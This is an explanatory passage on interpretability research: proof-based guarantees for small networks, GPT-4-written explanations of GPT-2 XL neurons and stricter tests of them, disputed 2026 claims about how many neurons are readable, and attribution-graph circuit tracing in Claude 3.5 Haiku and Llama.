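The second proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network gets the relevant ones right, it must also get sequences that mix more numbers right. This shortens the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next step shortens it by a factor of only 16 and lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The networks' actual accuracy doesn't change, so the lost points come from what the explanation leaves out or simplifies. Among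 proofs of similar length, the guarantees tended to be better for networks that matched the simplified explanation more closely.

The main obstacle is small errors without any pattern. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the right answer leads by 5 and that 100 unexplained parts of the network each shift this lead by 0.1, up or down. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel and typically total about 1, so the network is almost never wrong. But a proof that doesn't account for the directions must allow for a total of 10, enough to reverse the answer. Gross and colleagues had a similar problem when they simplified, one at a time, the matrices that determine attention. The worst case for the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

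This test is harder than most tests of explanations, because a plausible story about the wrong mechanism won't let a proof skip any cases. It is also narrow, because it measures only how well an explanation supports a claim about accuracy. A computer still has to carry out the two million calculations, which no person could follow. Gross and colleagues admit that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights.

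### Longer proofs, smaller networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later extended the method to networks that learn group operations, which include modular addition, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). According to a summary in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee for a proof of the same length.

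That 2026 paper tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand. It uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The crosscoder rewrites the activations of many layers as a single list of features, and the paper shows how to turn that list into a proof. The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. They got a meaningful guarantee for individual neuron layers but not for the whole model, because the errors from interacting features are too large.

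Another approach estimates a network's loss without allowing for the worst case. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) proposes that someone who understands a network should be able to estimate its loss from the weights alone, at least as accurately as by running it on random examples with the same amount of computing. Unlike a proof, such an estimate can assume that unexplained errors mostly cancel. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that meets this standard of accuracy for wide networks with random weights. The paper conjectures that a method of this kind can always match sampling if it can also use the history of how the weights were trained or selected. If so, we could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, so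 this result doesn't show that the approach can explain what networks learn in training.

Even tiny trained networks are hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center in 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights and biases, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. It mentions modular addition as an earlier attempt at full understanding. According to *AlgZoo*, the field is not close to fully understanding the networks in the collection. The addition network is more than 150 times larger than the biggest of these, but it was easier to explain because its weights repeat the same few waves, and mathematicians already had a short notation for waves.

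## One sentence for each of 307,200 neurons

The addition network was readable because its weights repeat a few waves. No known pattern of this kind explains a whole language model, which has to handle grammar, football and tax law. In May 2023, OpenAI tried a much rougher kind of translation on GPT-2 XL, a language model it had released in 2019, with about 1.5 billion weights and 307,200 neurons. It used its newer model GPT-4 to write a short explanation of what makes each neuron fire.

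Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) describe the project in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Nick Cammarata came up with the idea three years before he wrote that neural networks are already clean.

### Explain, simulate, compare

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the method in three steps. First, GPT-4 receives a sequence of tokens with the neuron's activation on each, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. One example, from The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, is "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". GPT-4 then uses only the explanation to estimate the neuron's activation on each token of some text. Finally, a program compares these estimates with the real activations.

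The score is the correlation coefficient between the two:

r = Σ(a_i − ā)(s_i − s̄) / √( Σ(a_i − ā)² · Σ(s_i − s̄)² )

Here a_i is the real activation on token i, s_i is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the real and simulated activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they show no such relation.

Take a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" and a text of six tokens, with made-up activations.

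| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 10 | 10 |
| but | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday | 2 | 10 |

The averages are 2 and 3.33. The numerator is 80, and the two sums of squares under the root are 80 and 133.3, so r = 80/√(80 · 133.3) = 0.77. The score is below 1 because the neuron hardly responds to Thursday. If the last word were "today" and both activations were 0, the score would be 1. The explanation would still be wrong about Thursday, but the text would no longer include the word needed to detect the error.

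OpenAI's announcement of the project says over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI interprets as covering most of what strongly activates the neuron. A later count puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons not very interesting. Cammarata has since written that the project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That would be about 5,200 neurons, so it is a separate result from the count of 1,700.

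A low score can mean that a neuron has several meanings, or that it has one meaning that GPT-4 missed. Some scores were certainly low because GPT-4 explained the neuron poorly. Its explanations were worse than those people wrote, and scores rose when OpenAI had it generate counterexamples and revise its explanation, or when a more capable model wrote the explanations. But scores also rose when OpenAI trained networks with different activation functions, so they depend on the network being explained too. OpenAI also said that some neurons may do something too complex for any short sentence, or represent a concept that people have no word for.

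Even a high-scoring explanation leaves out much of what the neuron does. A neuron that fires on full stops might help the network start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, but the explanation would be "full stops" in both cases. The explanations also leave out the mechanism that makes the neuron fire. OpenAI therefore warned that even high-scoring ones could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they are "simply describing a correlation" between the text and the neuron's firing.

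### A weekday neuron that missed Thursday

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the best of these explanations more strictly. They randomly selected 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8, and treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on everything that fits the description and nothing else.

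This claim can fail in two ways, so the researchers tested each neuron with two sets of sentences. For the first, they had GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. The share of these sentences that activated the neuron is the explanation's precision. For the second, they searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the explanation. The share that did is the recall. In a manual check, the researchers found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and they removed the faulty ones.

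For the top 0.6% of explanations, average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired for Wednesday but not in a sentence about Thursday, and it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for four-digit years responded to 1959 but not to 2003. The explanations are far better than chance, since they scored 0.56 on a combined measure and explanations paired with random neurons scored zero, but they are still a poor basis for predicting when a neuron will fire.

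Nor did the GPT-4 score help to pick out the good ones. Among the 300 neurons, its correlation with the combined measure was −0.1.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad explanation can get a high score. OpenAI calculated the score on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what it predicts is wrong. But if one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is

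1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%

so the mistake will almost always go unnoticed. Bills and colleagues had seen signs of this themselves, as their contributions statement credits Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

In OpenAI's defence, Huang's test counts a neuron as firing whenever its activation is above zero, while OpenAI claimed only to explain the strongest activations. If a neuron fires strongly for days of the week and weakly for many other words, the explanation "days of the week" would do well by OpenAI's standard but have low recall in Huang's test. This difference doesn't excuse low precision, because a neuron that doesn't fire for Thursday isn't a days-of-the-week neuron by either standard.

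### Swapping one year for another

A neuron can respond to years even if the network doesn't use it to work with years. Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons were used by copying activations between prompts. Given "The year after 2023 is", the network should continue with 2024. The researchers ran it on "The year after 2000 is", recorded the activations of the neurons under test, and substituted them while the network processed the 2023 prompt. If the network gets the year from these neurons, the output should change to 2001.

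They tried this on groups of neurons because a network may spread a concept over many neurons. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. The concepts in these tasks covered about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations. For each task, they ranked the neurons in three ways: at random, by the GPT-4 score of the relevant explanations, and by how closely the neurons' activations followed the relevant words in the test prompts. They then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, and measured how often the output changed as expected.

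Picking neurons by their explanations worked about as well as picking them at random on most tasks. Explanations about numbers did better than random, but far worse than the ranking by activations. The top 20% of first-layer neurons in the activation ranking accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping them all. So the network has neurons that carry these concepts, but OpenAI's explanations mostly failed to identify them.

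The activation ranking had an advantage because it used the test prompts themselves, whereas GPT-4 had written its explanations without knowing the tasks. That may account for some of the gap, but it can't explain why GPT-4's sentences did no better than chance.

Huang and colleagues also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the network's answer in the expected way, a result that is harder to blame on GPT-4. The groups that worked contained hundreds of neurons. If 300 neurons jointly carry the year, even a perfect sentence about one of them won't help anyone predict what happens when that neuron changes, because the other 299 outweigh it. This is the main reason the researchers doubt that single neurons are the right thing to explain.

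They also doubt that English is the right language for explanations. The explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether question marks count. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover mozzarella or all Italian cooking. They suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better.

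### Formulas, guarantees and several sentences

One formal alternative is a logical formula, which combines simple concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Its score is the number of cases that both fit the formula and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. In a made-up example, a neuron fires on 100 tokens in a test text.

| Formula | Tokens that fit | Of these, tokens that activate the neuron | Score |
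|---|---|---|---|
| weekday | 80 | 50 | 50/130 = 0.38 |
| weekday or holiday | 110 | 75 | 75/135 = 0.56 |
| (weekday or holiday) and not Thursday | 95 | 75 | 75/120 = 0.63 |

The meaning of "related to" is unambiguous here, and the tradeoff between accuracy and length is visible, since each added concept improves the score but makes the formula longer. At the extreme, a formula that lists all 100 tokens, with enough context to pick each one out, scores 1 but is useless as an explanation because it only repeats the data.

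The number of possible formulas also grows quickly with length. With 1,000 concepts and three ways of attaching each new one ("or", "and", "and not"), there are 1,000 formulas with one concept, 3 million with two and 9 billion with three, counting duplicates. A program that keeps only the most promising formulas at each length may therefore miss the best one. An exact search can guarantee finding the best formula of a given length, but only for the text and list of concepts it uses. If the list doesn't include sarcasm, an exact search won't help explain a neuron that detects it.

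A different kind of guarantee concerns the test itself. Twenty test phrases per neuron give only a rough idea of an explanation's precision. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how many independent random tests are enough to get within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Testing a neuron's explanation on 738 phrases guarantees a margin of error of 0.05 with 95% confidence. With 20 phrases, the guaranteed margin is about 0.30, so a measured precision of 0.64 for one neuron could reflect a true precision anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.94. Huang's averages over 300 neurons are much more reliable. To guarantee the 0.05 margin for all 307,200 neurons at once, we can divide the permitted 5% risk of error equally among them, which raises the number of phrases per neuron to only 3,265, or about a billion in total. That is a lot of computing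 but no great obstacle in principle.

This guarantee holds only for phrases drawn in the same way as the test phrases. If GPT-3.5 tends to list Monday and Friday as examples of weekdays, the result may be precise and still miss the problem with Thursday. The guarantee also can't improve an explanation, so in OpenAI's case it would only establish, with high confidence, that most of the sentences were poor.

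If a neuron responds to several things, the obvious solution is to write several sentences. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a group of language-model agents to break a neuron's behaviour into small, falsifiable conditions. It then groups conditions with similar meanings and explains each group separately. A neuron might get one description about causes and another about prepositions. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, a version without the final refinement step seems to have needed about five descriptions per neuron.

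Five accurate sentences are better than one vague one, but the number of sentences depends on how finely the program groups the conditions. If it merges "weekdays" and "holidays" into "days people plan around", it counts two meanings as one. Anyone who counts a neuron's meanings has to choose how finely to group the conditions, and that choice greatly affects the next set of figures.

### From 1.7% to 90%

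In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata reported far more readable neurons than his project had found in 2023. He returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. In Alibaba's much newer Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls these audits preliminary.

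"Pole" most naturally means one of the two directions in which a neuron can activate. A ReLU neuron has only one, since its activation can't fall below zero. A neuron in Qwen3 multiplies two numbers calculated from the same input, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The texts that produce these two extremes may have nothing in common.

Counting poles makes a network look more readable than counting neurons. If a neuron is strongly positive for weekdays and strongly negative for recipes, each pole has one meaning, so both count as successes. Counted as a neuron, it has two unrelated meanings. And if 90% of poles have one meaning, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 81% of neurons have one meaning at each pole. Counting poles separately is reasonable because a later part of the network can respond differently to positive and negative values, but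 the result shouldn't be read as a percentage of neurons.

| Network | What the researchers counted | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All neurons | Simulation score of at least 0.8 | 0.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All neurons | The project's most generous measure | About 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 sampled neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

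At least three things changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures: the network, the unit and the standard. Mowshowitz, who thinks the essay is good work, also says the two aren't directly comparable. The 70% is a better comparison because it concerns the same network. The problem is the standard, not sampling error, since 500 neurons give a margin of only about four percentage points.

In 2023 a neuron passed if GPT-4 could write a short sentence and then use it to predict the neuron's activations, whereas in 2026 it passed if its activations had one main theme. A neuron can meet either standard without meeting the other. The description "cat faces and car fronts" might predict activations very well for a neuron with two meanings. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron with a single meaning, a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative, but a model that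 had to guess this neuron's activation on every token could easily score poorly.

Better tools must account for some of the rise. OpenAI had already found that more capable models write better explanations, and the models of 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4. Cammarata also describes a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on a set of web addresses encoded in what looked like random characters. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words. This connection is more convincing than a loose theme because anyone can decode the addresses and check.

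### Where a weak activation stops counting

Cammarata says that the share of neurons with one function depends on several choices, and that a big one is how weak an activation still counts. For example, a neuron that fires strongly for the Titanic also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. A neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly for people connected with him and for his supporters' red hats.

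Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the Titanic neuron is active on 2,000 tokens out of a million. On 200 of them, all about the Titanic, its activation is at least half its maximum. The other 1,800 have weaker activations and concern other ships and machines. If an auditor reads only the 200 strongest tokens, the neuron appears to have a single meaning. If she reads the top 0.1% of all tokens, 800 of the 1,000 have weak activations, and "the Titanic" describes only a fifth of what she reads. Huang's standard counts any activation above zero, so the explanation's recall would be 10%.

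Cammarata argues that looking further down mostly adds related things and rarely shows that the neuron is an arbitrary mixture. In the sets he has examined more closely, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when considering strong activations, though the samples are small. He also prefers to judge each neuron individually rather than set one threshold for all. That may be sensible for exploring a network, but it makes the total hard to reproduce, because two careful people can choose different thresholds and get different percentages.

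Weak activations can also matter. If the 200 strong activations average 8 and the 1,800 weak ones average 1, the strong ones add up to 1,600 and the weak ones to 1,800. More than half of this neuron's total output would then come from text unrelated to the Titanic.

Errors can also go the other way. One of the tools attributed an unrelated function to the Titanic neuron, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the text before each token. Cammarata says apparent extra functions almost always turn out like this on closer inspection. He doesn't think a single score matters much, and says he included one because early readers felt lost without it.

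The new descriptions of the 500 GPT-2 XL neurons could be scored with the old tests. This would involve simulating activations from each sentence and calculating their correlation with the real ones, then measuring precision and recall on fresh text at several thresholds. High scores would mean that most of the improvement since 2023 is real, while if they were still low, much of it would be due to the new standard.

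### A label for every part

The strongest praise for the essay came from OpenAI employees, one of whom said it might go down as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had talked in recent months with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, about a possible acquisition or partnership. Those talks are a reason to give more weight to specialists elsewhere, though they don't make the praise insincere.

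Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. Hindustan Times illustrates his worry about combinations of neurons with a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but Huang's swapping experiments support the point, because their effects appeared only when many neurons changed together. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question.

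Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay makes the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Potts co-wrote Huang's paper, in which explanations with impressive scores failed a stricter test.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, gives some independent support for studying neurons directly. It reports that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, and it uses neurons to trace circuits that affect a model's output. So researchers may not need a second network to break the first into usable parts. But this result concerns how few neurons are needed to describe a computation, and people can understand that description only if they can understand the neurons in it.

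The critics' remarks here answered the essay, so they are not a verdict on the technical companion paper that Goodfire has since published.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gave the most pessimistic estimate. According to *Media Monitor*, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. It is hard to see how anyone could measure this, but the figure can be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because Cammarata is counting the parts he can label. Hilton has argued elsewhere that someone who understands a network should be able to estimate its loss from the weights alone, and labels are far from enough to do that. GPT-2 XL has about 4,900 weights for every neuron, so even 307,200 perfect sentences about when its neurons fire wouldn't explain how 1.5 billion weights make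 them fire, or what the network does after they fire.

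## Tracing one answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Labels for single neurons don't explain how a language model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for tracing that process one prompt at a time and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. The researchers believed that superposition made neurons too hard to interpret, so they first used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to represent the neurons' computation with a much larger number of features.

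### Rewriting activations as a list

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a layer's activations x into a list of feature activations f, which is usually much longer than x. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from the list:

f = ReLU(W_enc·(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b₁

The encoder weights W_enc determine when each feature is active, and the decoder weights W_dec determine what an active feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training looks for weights that make this sum small:

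|x − x̂|² + λ·(number of active features)

The first part penalises lost information and the second penalises long descriptions. In practice, programmers replace the count with something smoother, such as the sum of the feature activations, because a count has no slope that training can use.

The made-up layer of four neurons that stored six features in pairs shows why the penalty helps. A cat face sets neurons A and B to 1. An autoencoder that copies the four neurons would rebuild the cat perfectly with two active features, so if λ is 0.1, its loss is 0.2. An autoencoder with one feature for each pair would also rebuild the cat perfectly, but with one active feature and a loss of 0.1. The penalty therefore pushes training towards a "cat face" feature instead of copies of individual neurons. If λ were above 2, though, the loss would be lowest with every feature off, because failing to rebuild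 the cat adds only 1² + 1² = 2.

Researchers label each feature much as they label neurons, by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. They also check which next tokens the feature makes more likely. Labeling is easy for a feature that activates on the word "digital" and harder for the abstract features in the middle of a network. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human-written ones more reliable.

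### What the list gets wrong

The reconstruction always loses something, partly because even millions of features aren't enough for every concept in a large model. A longer list of features loses less, but it tends to split a concept into several narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and the features became less general as the list grew.

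The penalty on active features helps to explain the splitting. If a list contains "weekday" and "Monday" as separate features, the word "Monday" activates both. If the Monday feature also represents "weekday", only one feature needs to be active and the penalty is smaller, so the "weekday" feature stops firing on Mondays. Researchers call this absorption. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. Labelling it "American cities" would wrongly imply that it fires for those two.

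Retraining the autoencoder from different random starting values can also produce a different list of features. Several lists may rebuild the activations about equally well, and the loss doesn't determine which one matches the network's own features. Some boundaries between features may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the network.

The labels also add errors. Ameisen and colleagues say their interpretations are typically "much too coarse" to account for exactly when a feature is active. In arithmetic, where they could check a feature on every input, they found that labelling features from example texts alone had led to numerous mistakes.

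### Replacing part of the model

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not the step from one point to the next. A transcoder has a similar design but reads what goes into a layer of neurons and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for the neurons. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

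ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k ≤ ℓ) W_(k→ℓ) · a_k

where a_k lists the activations of the features that read from layer k, and W_(k→ℓ) holds the decoder weights from those features to layer ℓ. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features. On average about 235 were active for each token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Replacing the neuron layers with the transcoder gives what the researchers call a replacement model. They tested replacements for a smaller research model with 18 layers, and the best one predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Even so, a model that differs from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

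The researchers therefore patch the replacement for each prompt they study. They add whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes", which nobody can label or trace to a source. They also fix attention, which moves information between tokens, at the values it had in the original model. The patched model's output then matches the original's exactly, but only because these corrections guarantee it.

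With attention and a rescaling step fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a multiplication. If feature s has activation a_s, its effect on feature t is

a_s · w_(s→t)

and all the effects that arrive at t add up to its activation before the threshold. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a "Texas" feature receives 2.0 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.6 from a "state" feature and 0.4 from an error node. The Dallas feature supplies 67% of the total, and 13% comes from something unreadable.

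An attribution graph is a map of these effects. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest next tokens, and its edges are the effects between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph by scoring how much each node influences the output along every path. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If the Texas feature supplies half the input to a feature that promotes "Austin", the path from Dallas through Texas has a strength of 0.67 · 0.5, or about 0.33. With all the shares in a table A, the program adds up paths of every length:

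B = A + A² + A³ + …

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym-completion prompt to four sizes.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
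| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes. Shrinking the graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowers the score by a third.

Larger graphs still have hundreds of nodes after pruning, so the researchers group the remaining nodes by hand into "supernodes". In the acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered, so the researchers merged the three features into one supernode. They also leave out features they consider necessary but boring, such as those indicating that an addition problem is about numbers. They deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour the final diagram covers, so the completeness scores apply to the pruned graph, not to the diagram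 most readers see.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might identify the state and then find its capital. It might also have learned a direct link from Dallas to Austin from similar sentences in its training data. Both mechanisms would give the same answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found two routes to the answer in the attribution graph. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups then jointly activate "say Austin". The other route connects Dallas directly to Austin, skipping Texas.

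The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing activations in Haiku itself. They settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

| Features they suppressed | Effect inside Haiku | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas features fell; "say a capital" barely changed | Other state capitals |
| Capital | "Say a capital" fell; Texas barely changed | – |
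| Say a capital | – | Words that aren't capitals |

They also ran the prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and found a matching group of "California" features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a stored link from Dallas to Austin, this swap should not have produced California's capital, because Dallas was still in the prompt. In some swaps with places that aren't American states, the new features had to be activated more strongly, and the researchers suggest that such features may fit less naturally into this circuit.

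The effects inside Haiku are weaker evidence than the changed answers. Lindsey and colleagues held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so some effects in those layers had to match the graph's direct connections. They also typically tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They therefore regard the changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

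The explanation "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" describes a real mechanism, which a heatmap over the prompt could not do. It is incomplete because it leaves out the shortcut, and the experiments don't establish how much each route contributes. It also doesn't explain how Haiku's weights connect Dallas to Texas, or whether the same route works for every other American city.

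### Three prompts out of four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes. The overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, but testing it can take longer. Anthropic says on its website that each circuit takes a few hours to understand, even for prompts of only tens of words.

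One common reason the method fails is that it takes attention as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku chose B. According to the graph, it did so because of a feature active on tokens following "(B)". The graph doesn't explain how Haiku picked out 1945, because that happened through attention. The researchers found many cases where this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

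The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default for questions, and features for well-known people switch them off. To explain why Haiku answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, somebody has to notice that the "can't answer" features are missing from the graph. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

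Some of what makes a graph readable can also make it less faithful. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features in the first layer, and for this kind of prompt it reduced the average path length from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the longer graph contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, and the shorter graph hid them. If Haiku works that way, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism.

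To measure this problem more generally, the researchers made the same changes in the patched replacement and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Long chains of cause and effect are therefore the least dependable part of a graph, although they are often the part most needed to explain an answer.

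### The same circuit in ordinary neurons

Anthropic released its tracing tools to the public in May 2025. The tools work on popular models whose weights anyone can download, and people can explore the graphs on a website called Neuronpedia (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Other researchers then questioned whether circuit tracing needs a learned list of features.

Arora and colleagues, who reported in 2026 that circuits are as sparse in neurons as in autoencoder features, tested this on grammar. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". Let m be the lead of the right verb over the wrong one. To test a circuit, they replaced every neuron outside it with its average activation and calculated

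faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where "none" means that they had replaced everything. With made-up numbers, if the lead is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything replaced and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. They also replaced the circuit itself and kept the rest, which should bring the same fraction close to 0 if the circuit includes everything that matters.

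In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests. Sparse autoencoder features did no better at that size. Neurons had looked worse in earlier studies partly because those studies measured a layer's output after its weights had mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers closed the rest of the gap by replacing integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep networks, with a method that treats each non-linear step as a fixed multiplication.

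This doesn't settle whether neurons are as good as Anthropic's features, because the comparison used autoencoders for Llama rather than cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but in a test that set all weak neuron activations to zero. Arora and colleagues object that Anthropic never reported the obvious comparison, running its tracing method on unaltered neurons.

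They also repeated the Dallas example in a chat version of Llama. Their program found 257 important neurons. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups like Anthropic's. Changing the activations in any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL, but they studied an older model and swapped in activations from other prompts instead of scaling them up or down.

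The group labels are neater than the descriptions of the neurons in them. The "Dallas" group has two neurons, one described as responding mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons is described as responding to "words ending in 'un'". The researchers knew what Anthropic had found, so they knew which groups to look for among the 257. The interventions show that the groups affect the answer, but the six groups contain only 23 neurons, so they are a selective summary of the circuit.

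### Letting a language model read the graph

Grouping nodes by hand takes time, and two people may group them differently. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process. For each neuron, the program calculates which input tokens contributed to its activation and which next tokens it made more or less likely. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models then write the labels. The words around a strong activation are often not enough to explain why a neuron fired, and beyond the first three layers of Llama, the preceding eight tokens became less and less adequate.

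An expert and a language model labelled the same eight groups from the Texas circuit, and a simulator scored the labels by correlation, much as OpenAI had done for single neurons. Labels for what activates a group averaged 0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the model. Labels for a group's effect on the output averaged 0.65 for the expert and 0.81 for the model. The model had an advantage because its labels were the best of twenty attempts. Predicting scores is also a narrower task than understanding the circuit.

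When the program did the grouping itself, it sorted the neurons for the state-capital questions into 64 groups, a number the researchers had chosen. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. So the group affects the answer, but its label merges the city and the state, the two steps the original example was meant to separate.

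In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a simpler method, giving OpenAI's GPT-5 mini a written description of each feature in a graph and asking it to sort the features into named groups. The graphs came from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Annotating a graph of about 80 nodes this way cost three to six cents, while a full manual annotation takes a researcher one or two hours.

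The researchers tested it on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with an American state as the intermediate step and half with a country. GPT-5 mini produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of them. It missed the relevant features in two of the others, and the pruned graph for the third contained none. This result is weaker than it sounds because GPT-5 mini also read each question, so it could infer that there should be a "Texas" group and might then assemble one from loosely related features. The researchers partly addressed this concern by showing that suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely.

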